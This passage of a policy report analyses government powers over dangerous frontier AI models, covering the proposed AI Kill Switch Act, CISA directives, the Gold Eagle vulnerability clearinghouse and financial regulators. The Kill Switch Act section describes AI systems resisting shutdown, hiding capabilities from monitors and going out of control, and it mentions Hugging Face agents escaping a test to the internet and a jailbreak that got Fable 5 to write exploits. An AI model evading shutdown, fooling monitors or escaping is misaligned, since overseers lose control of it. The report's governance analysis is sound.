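Neither law would help much against a dangerous model, because an excluded developer can keep selling to everyone else. Exclusion can still seriously threaten the developer's income. Anthropic told the California court that Hegseth's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

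### Treasury's two positions

On March 2, Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic products. The Treasury later advised banks to use the company's model to defend themselves, which could understandably have left them unsure whether the government considered Anthropic dangerous or essential.

The two positions did not conflict legally by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Hegseth's February 27 announcement would have forced a bank with a military contract to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, but Lin blocked it in March. The Justice Department also told her court that the § 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for non-military work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

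The government still coordinated poorly. Treasury had removed Anthropic's tools from its systems within a week of Trump's order, so its staff had less chance to learn about the products they would soon recommend. Other agencies also reversed course. The District Court record cites April news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. It also shows that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving the model to anyone outside the company.

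### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. The bill would give shutdown powers to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. The bill does not name a role for the NSA director, who sets the federal capability threshold.

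The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside red-teaming (simulated attacks) or other structured testing. Four kinds of event would count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down an AI system.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
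- A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary could then order a response proportionate to the incident, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down. The developer would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify this, and the secretary would report to Congress.

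A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations, in both cases after notice and a chance for a hearing.

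The bill's provisions are clearer than the ones Commerce used in June. It specifies who decides and what finding the decision requires, and it applies to both American and foreign users. It also provides for an appeal, which Commerce's June 30 letter did not.

Developers would also have to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and stop their systems. CISA would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. The proposed law would cover systems developed using computing worth more than $100 million at market prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

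The revenue test could exclude the newest models, which matter most. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025. If "such technology" means the particular system, the law would not cover a new model in its first year, however much the developer had earned from older ones. If it means all of a developer's large systems together, revenue from the older models would count. CISA could settle the question by rule, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

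### Whether a merely capable model is covered

The bill would let the secretary issue an emergency order to shut down a model only after an incident has happened, so skill at hacking would not be enough. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only as something CISA should consider when it writes rules about what developers must be able to do. The secretary probably could not have used this power to shut down Mythos Preview in April, since its skill at finding flaws was not an incident.

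Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill more broadly, as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the bill's text does not fit either case well.

In the Fable 5 case, the known trigger was a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found, probably through structured testing, and no damage followed. The secretary would have had a stronger case for an order if a real attacker had used the jailbreak, because a model that writes exploits against its developer's instructions is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. On that reading, one criminal's jailbreak could justify an order long before the damage reached $100 million. The proposed law's wording allows this reading, though the phrase "loss of control" suggests that Congress would have something more like a runaway system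 in mind.

The Hugging Face agents went out of control during an internal test, and the bill's exemption for testing seems to cover that. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which has no such definition, and OpenAI would surely rely on that phrase.

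The breach did not shape the bill's text, since the copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, but it may have sped up the bill's introduction. The bill would cover such accidents if it removed the testing exemption for systems that escape. To cover a dangerous capability before an accident happens, it would need a different trigger, such as a finding by the NSA director that a model had crossed the federal threshold.

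### The case against the bill

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a required off switch is itself a weakness that attackers would try to exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access, and a researcher found a serious flaw in it the next year. As banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who seized the switch could disable many of them at once. The piece also warns that foreign governments will avoid American systems that Washington can turn off.

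The Clipper Chip gave the government its own means of access, whereas under this bill the developer would operate the switch, which weakens the comparison. Developers of hosted models can already shut them down, as Anthropic showed in June. The bill would add some risk, for example from forged shutdown orders, but much of the danger exists without it. The worry about foreign customers is harder to dismiss, because they have already seen from the June order that a shutdown can happen.

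Shutting down a model also takes a tool away from defenders, as the June order did. The sponsors reply that the government's response would match the severity of the incident, starting with a slowdown where that was enough. The bill's text partly supports them. It requires orders to be proportionate, and it requires CISA, when writing its rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But it doesn't require the secretary to keep a model available to vetted defenders, as Commerce eventually did with Mythos 5.

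The sponsors' announcement does not address the danger of an attack on the switch. Moran argues more generally that people must remain able to control the technology they build. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. The comparison is a fair argument for having an off switch, but it is little help in working out how to protect one.

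In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus and his party takes control of the chamber.

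## Warning and repair by national cyber agencies

National cyber agencies work on the flaws that a model can find, while the powers described so far act on the model or its developer. Most of those powers need a trigger such as an export, a war or an incident, but the agencies can start as soon as somebody reports a flaw. In the United States this work belongs mainly to CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, which can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems but can only advise almost everyone else.

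### What a CERT does with a flaw

A national computer emergency response team, or CERT, issues warnings and coordinates repairs. The model for these teams was the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which dates from 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. A CERT usually handles a flaw in six steps:

1. It receives a report from a researcher, a company or an AI developer.
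2. Its analysts validate the report by checking that the flaw is real and new.
3. They rank the flaw by how much damage an attacker could do with it and how many systems it exposes.
4. They notify the software's makers privately and agree on a date for publication. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, even if no patch exists.
5. They publish an advisory. The flaw gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.
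6. They press operators to install the patch.

AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. According to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*, AI tools are flooding the CVE database with new flaws, and the quality of its data has fallen sharply. Validation may be getting easier, because people who use models such as Mythos have become better at separating real flaws from false alarms. Patching is still slow. The security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The security company Tenable cites a Verizon study in which organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws examined in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

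A CERT can do its work without deciding whether a model is too dangerous or its developer careless. In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, but any new flaw the model had found would have needed a patch regardless of who was right. A CERT can also act when the model is Chinese, when anyone can download its weights, or when nobody knows which model found the flaw. But somebody has to report the flaw to it. If officials learn only that a new model is very good at hacking, a CERT can tell operators to patch faster but can't identify the flaws they need to fix.

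### Whom CISA can order to act

Federal information-security law lets the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, give civilian agencies two kinds of order. Binding operational directives set standing rules, while emergency directives respond to a particular threat and can take effect within hours. In December 2020, after Russian spies had tampered with SolarWinds' Orion network software, CISA told agencies on a Sunday night to disconnect it and report back by noon on Monday. Neither order covers the military, the intelligence agencies or other national security systems. A 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA director a similar power over national security systems.

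| Tool | Who has to obey | What CISA can require |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive | Civilian federal agencies | Immediate steps, such as disconnecting a product |
| Binding operational directive | Civilian federal agencies | Patching deadlines and other standing rules |
| Subpoena | Companies such as internet providers | The identity of a vulnerable system's owner, so that CISA can warn the owner |
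| Incident-reporting rule, once in force | Critical infrastructure companies that the rule covers | Reports of serious attacks and ransom payments |
| Advisory | Nobody | Nothing |

CISA's main response to faster hacking is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on June 10. It builds on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used, which CISA has kept since 2021. Agencies must now rank each flaw by four criteria:

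- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether the flaw is on the list
- whether an attacker could automate the exploit
- how much control a successful attack would give

CyberScoop reported that an agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies can put off less important repairs. They had 60 days to update their procedures and have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines.

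Three days is much shorter than the 15 days an older directive allowed for critical flaws in internet-facing systems, but still long compared with the 31 minutes Mythos took to write a Windows exploit. The list also lags, because a flaw joins it only after someone has exploited it. A zero-day that a model has found but nobody has used therefore cannot meet all four criteria. The earlier directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

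The directive affects some companies outside government through their contracts. It does not bind contractors directly, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run federal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory by December 7. Hospitals and water companies that do no federal work don't have to follow these rules, but CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, "strongly encourages" them to do so (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

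### The missing reporting rule and the expiring law

CISA cannot warn others about attacks it doesn't know about, so Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to try to fix this. The act requires critical infrastructure companies to tell CISA about substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). But companies do not have to comply until CISA issues a final rule, which will also settle questions about who must report.

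CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the rule, and then a target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and the rule was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Such reviews normally take up to 90 days, so publication could slip into 2027. Until the rule takes effect, CISA depends on companies that choose to fill in its form.

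Even a finished rule would give CISA little information about dangerous models. The victims of attacks would have to report them, but they may not know that an AI model was involved, and the rule would not cover a flaw that nobody has exploited.

Reports of unexploited flaws depend more on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, although it is older than the agency CISA. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats, including vulnerabilities, with the government or each other under its rules. Congress has let it lapse more than once and has renewed it for short periods, most recently until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks and utilities want it extended to 2035, and the administration has asked for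 ten years. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech.

If the law lapses, companies can still report flaws, but their lawyers will have more reason to advise against it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that short renewals also discourage reporting to some extent, because companies cannot plan around protections that may soon disappear.

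### What the June order told agencies to repair

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, of June 2, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand government services that use AI for defence, and help others get defensive tools. Where appropriate, those tools include the covered frontier models that the NSA director designates. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the possible recipients.

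Directive 26-04 came out eight days later and serves the first purpose. CISA had probably been working on it already, since eight days is very little time to write rules for the whole civilian government. CISA's notice does not address small operators' access to powerful models. Such access could help them more than another advisory would, though a rural hospital may have nobody on staff who can use such a model or act on its findings.

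The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director. The government launched it on July 14, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. Its work has three parts:

- It coordinates scanning, so that several teams do not search the same software while nobody checks the rest.
- It finds flaws and validates reports of them. A senior official told reporters that the tools would include Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.
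- It decides which repairs matter most and helps to distribute patches.

Anyone can submit a report through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CERT/CC has run a system of that name since 2020, although the White House presented VINCE as a new platform. Gold Eagle focuses particularly on open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers have struggled with the large number of AI-generated reports. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything.

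### Whether the clearinghouse helps

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. A month later, it was still unclear how much Gold Eagle would achieve, and the government had not named the companies taking part.

Some critics think the government should have stayed out. Alex Stamos, who organised the June letter against the Fable 5 order, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing a great job. The Linux Foundation, the security company Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat have started similar projects. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues for leaving disclosure to a decentralised system of shared norms and presents Project Glasswing as a model.

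Glasswing found serious flaws much faster than open-source maintainers could patch them, so it supports the case for private discovery more than the case for private repair. A clearinghouse could help maintainers by removing duplicate reports, ranking the rest and sending a tested fix with each one. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had criticised the June order, sees "real value" in this work if the government does it well. She is less hopeful about coordinating scans, because researchers outside the programme will keep scanning whatever they like.

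Gold Eagle also creates a new danger, because its database of serious unpatched flaws is an obvious target for criminals and foreign spies. Companies also have legal worries. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, quotes a lawyer who warns that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws. The 2015 law is supposed to reduce that risk, so its expiry would hurt Gold Eagle directly.

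### Why the Treasury leads it

The order gave the leading role to the Treasury without explaining why, although CISA was the more obvious choice. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats under the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA.

The most likely reason is that the Treasury was already involved. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and Bessent was leading the response to the model. He also had far more political influence in the administration than an acting agency head. CISA had also lost staff and influence, which probably made the decision easier.

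Experts doubt that the Treasury can do the job well. Moussouris argues that coordinating repairs depends on trust, which researchers and software makers have built with CERT/CC and CISA over decades but do not have with the Treasury. Stamos wants the government to restaff CISA instead. The arrangement makes some sense for banks, but less for hospitals or for volunteers who maintain open-source code.

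In November, attackers broke into systems at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime. The bureau took systems offline and did not disclose what information the attackers might have accessed, according to DiMolfetta's *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (2026). The breach will make it harder for the Treasury to persuade companies to hand over lists of unpatched flaws, though it is not evidence that the VINCE database is insecure, because Carnegie Mellon runs VINCE.

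CISA said in August that it was helping to run Gold Eagle, and it does much of the practical work. The division of labour may change again, because the White House was reorganising its cyber operations in late November after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

### CISA's staff and budget

CISA had roughly 3,400 employees in early 2025 and about 2,300 a year later. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 was about $2.9 billion, and the White House asked Congress to cut that by $491 million for 2026. The administration said the agency had strayed from its core mission into policing speech. A lapse in Homeland Security funding disrupted CISA's work in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

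CISA has started to rebuild. In September it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies and was setting up a new structure for working with industry, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). Recruits will take time to become useful, and rebuilding contacts with infrastructure operators takes longer than hiring. Losing staff and contacts matters more for CISA than it would for a regulator, because CISA mostly gives advice and needs staff whom utilities trust.

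CERT/CC has a similar problem. Moussouris says it lacks the money for enough analysts to handle a programme of Gold Eagle's size, and that reports could wait for weeks or months. Automation can sort reports quickly, but a person still has to persuade the software maker to act.

### When the government keeps a flaw secret

The US government also finds flaws itself, and it does not report all of them. Intelligence agencies use some to break into foreign systems. A procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides which flaws the government will disclose. Under its charter, which the White House published in November 2017, the process works as follows:

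1. An agency that finds a new and unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other participating agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw.
3. The interested agencies then have seven business days to try to agree.
4. A board decides whether to disclose the flaw or keep it. Its members come from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. An agency that disagrees can take the matter to the National Security Council.
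5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If it keeps the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

A routine case can therefore take about four weeks. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023 and did not publish how many it kept secret. At this pace, the process would struggle if federal analysts used AI models to find thousands of flaws.

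AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. A secret flaw is useful to a spy only until someone else finds and fixes it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscovered only about 6% of a set of secret flaws each year, which suggested that keeping one was fairly safe. If several companies' models can search the same code, that rate has probably risen, and a foreign intelligence service or a criminal is more likely to soon find a flaw the NSA has kept secret.

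The June order makes the NSA's position more awkward, because its director designates dangerous models and the agency may also get to use them before defenders do. The NSA could use that time to find flaws for its own operations. It might also prefer that defenders get a model late, because they would use it to fix flaws the agency relies on.

There are still good reasons to involve the NSA, including its knowledge of real attacks and its duty to defend national security systems. CPO Magazine mentions reports that the NSA and CISA have both used Mythos defensively, to look for weaknesses in the government's own code and networks. No public evidence shows that the NSA has misused early access to a model. The order allows restrictions on how the government may use a model, and a developer could ask officials to promise to report every flaw they find.

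Such a promise would be valuable because the charter has exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with outside partners. Neither the June order nor the Gold Eagle announcement mentions the process or explains whether the NSA may use an unpatched flaw that somebody reports to the clearinghouse. Researchers who worry about this can report directly to the software's maker, but then Gold Eagle learns less.

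### Britain's warning and Europe's 24-hour rule

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned organisations to prepare for a wave of patches as AI tools uncover flaws faster. Such a warning can go out before anyone has identified a particular flaw, which gives operators time to list their systems, replace products that no longer receive updates, and plan how to install many patches at once. But the NCSC cannot order a private company to do any of this.

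The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, so Britain has a similar conflict over whether to disclose flaws or keep them secret. GCHQ says its procedure starts from the assumption that it should disclose a flaw, and NCSC officials have a leading role in the decisions. AISI, which tests AI models, belongs to a civilian department, so Britain has separated rating models from intelligence work more clearly than the United States has.

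Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

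CIRCIA will collect reports from the victims of attacks, while the EU rule collects them from manufacturers, who can fix the flaw for every customer, so a single report can protect many more systems. One weakness the EU rule shares with CISA's list is that it applies only after an attacker has used the flaw. If a model found a thousand zero-days in a company's products and nobody exploited them, the company would not have to report any of them under this rule.

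In 2023, dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft, warning that governments would hold a list of unpatched flaws that hackers could steal and intelligence agencies could misuse. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries for security reasons. This reduces the danger of a leak but does not stop that country's own government from using the flaw.

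## Financial and other sector regulators

Finance officials were among the first in government to respond visibly to Mythos. On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about it. Bank regulators can inspect banks, examine their suppliers and order repairs, and some officials in other sectors have strong emergency powers. All of these officials act on the firms that might be attacked, and none can restrict the model.

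### The April 7 meeting

Bessent and Powell summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to Treasury headquarters, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend, but his bank was already a launch partner in Project Glasswing. The two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. No public account of the meeting mentions an order or a deadline.

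The meeting happened quickly partly because many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event. Anthropic had also briefed senior officials before the launch. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) adds that banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money.

The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and was unrelated to the dispute.

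Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had announced on the day of the meeting that it did not plan a general release, so the restriction did not depend on Bessent's or Powell's powers.

### Canada, Britain and the Financial Stability Board

The Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the country's major banks on April 10 through a standing group that, according to the Bank's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group*, runs crisis simulations and coordinates the response to serious disruptions. OSFI, the Canadian bank regulator, issued a bulletin later that month that named Mythos. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that firms patch faster, keep an up-to-date list of their systems, and isolate any system they cannot patch immediately. It also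 warns that frequent patching can cause outages, which is a problem for banks because their regulators want both quick repairs and uninterrupted service.

In Britain, a similar group met with the National Cyber Security Centre on April 22. Its co-chairs, the Bank of England and the industry body UK Finance, said afterwards that the industry was "prepared" (Insurance Journal, 2026). That was optimistic, given that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had said days earlier that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", and that British banks still had no access to Mythos at the end of May.

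The Bank, the British Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement on May 15. In the FCA version, they tell firms to find and fix flaws faster and at a larger scale, including flaws in suppliers' products and open-source code. They note at the end that the statement is not meant to add new expectations.

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions but cannot give them binding orders. The board was collecting its members' information on Mythos by April 20, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats* reported that Anthropic agreed in May to brief the board's members at Bailey's request.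 Financial authorities do not control model releases, so in a letter sent ahead of the G20 finance meetings that began on August 31, Bailey asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

### Why finance could move fast

Nobody used a legal power on April 7, but banks take such a warning seriously because their regulators already have a great deal of power over them.

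The first power is standing supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, examines national banks under 12 U.S.C. § 481, and the Federal Reserve examines the companies that own banks under 12 U.S.C. § 1844(c). Both assign permanent teams to the largest firms, so examiners can ask about a new threat the same day.

Regulators can also postpone a bank's examinations. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that by May 20 the Fed and the OCC had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to fix what Mythos had found. Dimon said he thought JPMorganChase had hundreds of people on the work full time. The pause was sensible if examinations would have tied up the same staff, and examiners stayed in contact with the banks in the meantime.

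If a bank refuses to fix a serious weakness, its regulator can order it to do so under 12 U.S.C. § 1818. The regulator must normally give notice and offer a hearing first, which takes weeks or months. But it can issue a temporary order that takes effect on delivery if the bank's conduct is likely to weaken it significantly or harm its depositors before the hearing ends. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to block the order.

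Banks must also report serious incidents within 36 hours. The OCC, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued this rule jointly in 2021, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2023) contains the OCC's version. It has two tests:

- The event must actually harm an information system or the data in it.
- The event must have materially disrupted the bank's services, an important line of business or operations that matter to US financial stability, or be reasonably likely to do so.

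The 36 hours start when the bank determines that both are true. A bank would therefore have nothing to report under this rule if it used Mythos to find a thousand flaws in its own software, or if it learned of a dangerous new model. The rule helps regulators spot a spreading attack, but they could not have learned about Mythos through it.

Under the Bank Service Company Act, in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*, a regulator may also examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. This power is valuable because a flaw in one payment processor's software can expose hundreds of banks. The bank must tell its regulator about the service arrangement within 30 days. A supplier must also alert its bank customers as soon as possible after an incident that is likely to disrupt its services for four hours or more.

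The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets stricter deadlines. A financial firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Firms may also report a significant cyber threat before any harm occurs, an option the American rule does not provide.

### What other regulators can order in an emergency

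| Sector | Who can give the order | What has to be true | What the order can require | Would a dangerous model alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | The bank's federal regulator | The bank's conduct threatens its condition or its depositors | Stopping a practice or fixing a weakness | No |
| Electricity | The energy secretary | The president has declared a grid security emergency | Any measure needed to keep the grid reliable | Probably not |
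| Pipelines, railways and aviation | The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Transport security needs immediate protection | Reporting, patching and other defences | Possibly |
| Telecoms | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | No general emergency power over cyber defence | Limits on risky equipment and on who may operate | No |
| Health | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for medical devices | A device could probably cause serious injury or death | An end to sales, and a recall | No |
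| Drinking water | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A deliberate act may endanger health, and state and local authorities have not acted | Whatever is necessary to protect health | Probably not |

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, gives the energy secretary the broadest of these powers. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the secretary can give orders to the owners and operators of critical electric infrastructure without notice or a hearing. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president issues another declaration. The president can declare an emergency before an attack happens, but only if the danger is imminent. A test report on a new model would not normally show imminent danger, but intelligence that a hostile state was about to use the model against the grid might. No president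 is known to have declared such an emergency.

Outside an emergency, large power companies follow binding cybersecurity standards that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. The patching deadlines are slow for 2026. A company has 35 days to assess a new security patch and another 35 to install it or plan another way to reduce the risk. Companies must report incidents much faster, within one hour of determining that an attack has compromised or disrupted certain important systems. The standards mostly cover the high-voltage network and leave local distribution to the states.

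The TSA has the most useful power against a threat that has not yet become an attack. Under 49 U.S.C. § 114(l), it can issue a security directive without public comment if it decides that transport security requires one immediately. The directive lasts up to 90 days unless an oversight board of senior officials ratifies it. The law does not require an incident or a presidential declaration, so the TSA could arguably respond to the existence of a model like Mythos by ordering pipeline companies to patch faster.

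In practice, the TSA has acted after attacks. Criminals forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest US fuel pipeline on May 7, 2021, and the TSA issued its first cyber directive for pipelines about three weeks later. It issued a second, more detailed directive in July. Operators complained that some of the second directive's requirements did not suit industrial equipment, and a year later the TSA replaced many of them with goals that companies could meet in their own way. An agency can write an order quickly, but it needs engineers who know how the order will affect a working pipeline.

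The FCC, by contrast, has dropped a security requirement. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into US phone networks, it ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. It withdrew that ruling in November. The FCC can still keep risky foreign equipment off the market and revoke a carrier's permission to operate, but neither power gets a flaw repaired quickly.

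Federal privacy rules require hospitals to protect electronic patient records. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces these rules mainly through investigations and fines, and it has no equivalent of the bank regulators' temporary order. The FDA can act faster, but only on medical devices. It could recall an infusion pump with a dangerous flaw but could not make a hospital fix its billing system.

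The EPA can intervene when an attack on a water system threatens people's health, but it has few standing rules and little power to make utilities prepare for an attack. Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act lets the agency issue orders when a deliberate act threatens the safety of drinking water. Utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their cyber risks every five years. In 2023, the EPA tried to make states check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Several states and water associations sued, a federal appeals court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it.

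### Sectors with no binding cyber power

No federal regulator has a general power to order cyber defences in food and farming, commercial property or most manufacturing. Chemical plants had binding security rules that covered cyberattacks until July 2023, when Congress let the underlying law expire. Telecoms has been in nearly the same position since the FCC's reversal.

The most important regulatory gap for a model like Mythos is in the software industry. Many of the flaws it found were in operating systems and browsers, which every other sector uses, but no American regulator supervises the security of the companies that make them the way the OCC supervises banks. A bank examiner can require a bank to install a patch but cannot require the software company to write one.

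### Whether supplier rules could reach an AI developer

Banks buy AI services, so an AI developer could become a supplier that financial regulators oversee. The extent of that oversight would depend on the country.

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act covers mainly clerical, accounting, statistical and similar work. It could plausibly apply to a developer whose model processes a bank's transactions, but less clearly to one whose model only searches the bank's code for flaws. The act puts bank-owned service companies under the same enforcement law as banks. For other suppliers, regulators would have to rely on a more general power to issue orders that carry out the act, and a developer could dispute its scope.

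Britain's "critical third parties" regime fits better. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then demand information from the supplier, set rules for it and enforce them. Pinsent Masons reports that the FCA has said the regime could cover AI providers on which the financial sector depends. But HM Treasury (2024) expects a designation to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, which is too slow for an emergency.

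No companies had been designated under the regime when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Meg Hillier, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained in April that the regime's powers were "sitting unused", as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported. In July the Treasury designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for their cloud services. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* specifies that oversight applies only to their services to the financial sector. Google also develops frontier models, but the designation gives regulators no control over which other customers Google serves.

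Under DORA, EU authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data-centre, network and financial-technology companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among them. As a last resort, national regulators can tell financial firms to stop using a designated supplier.

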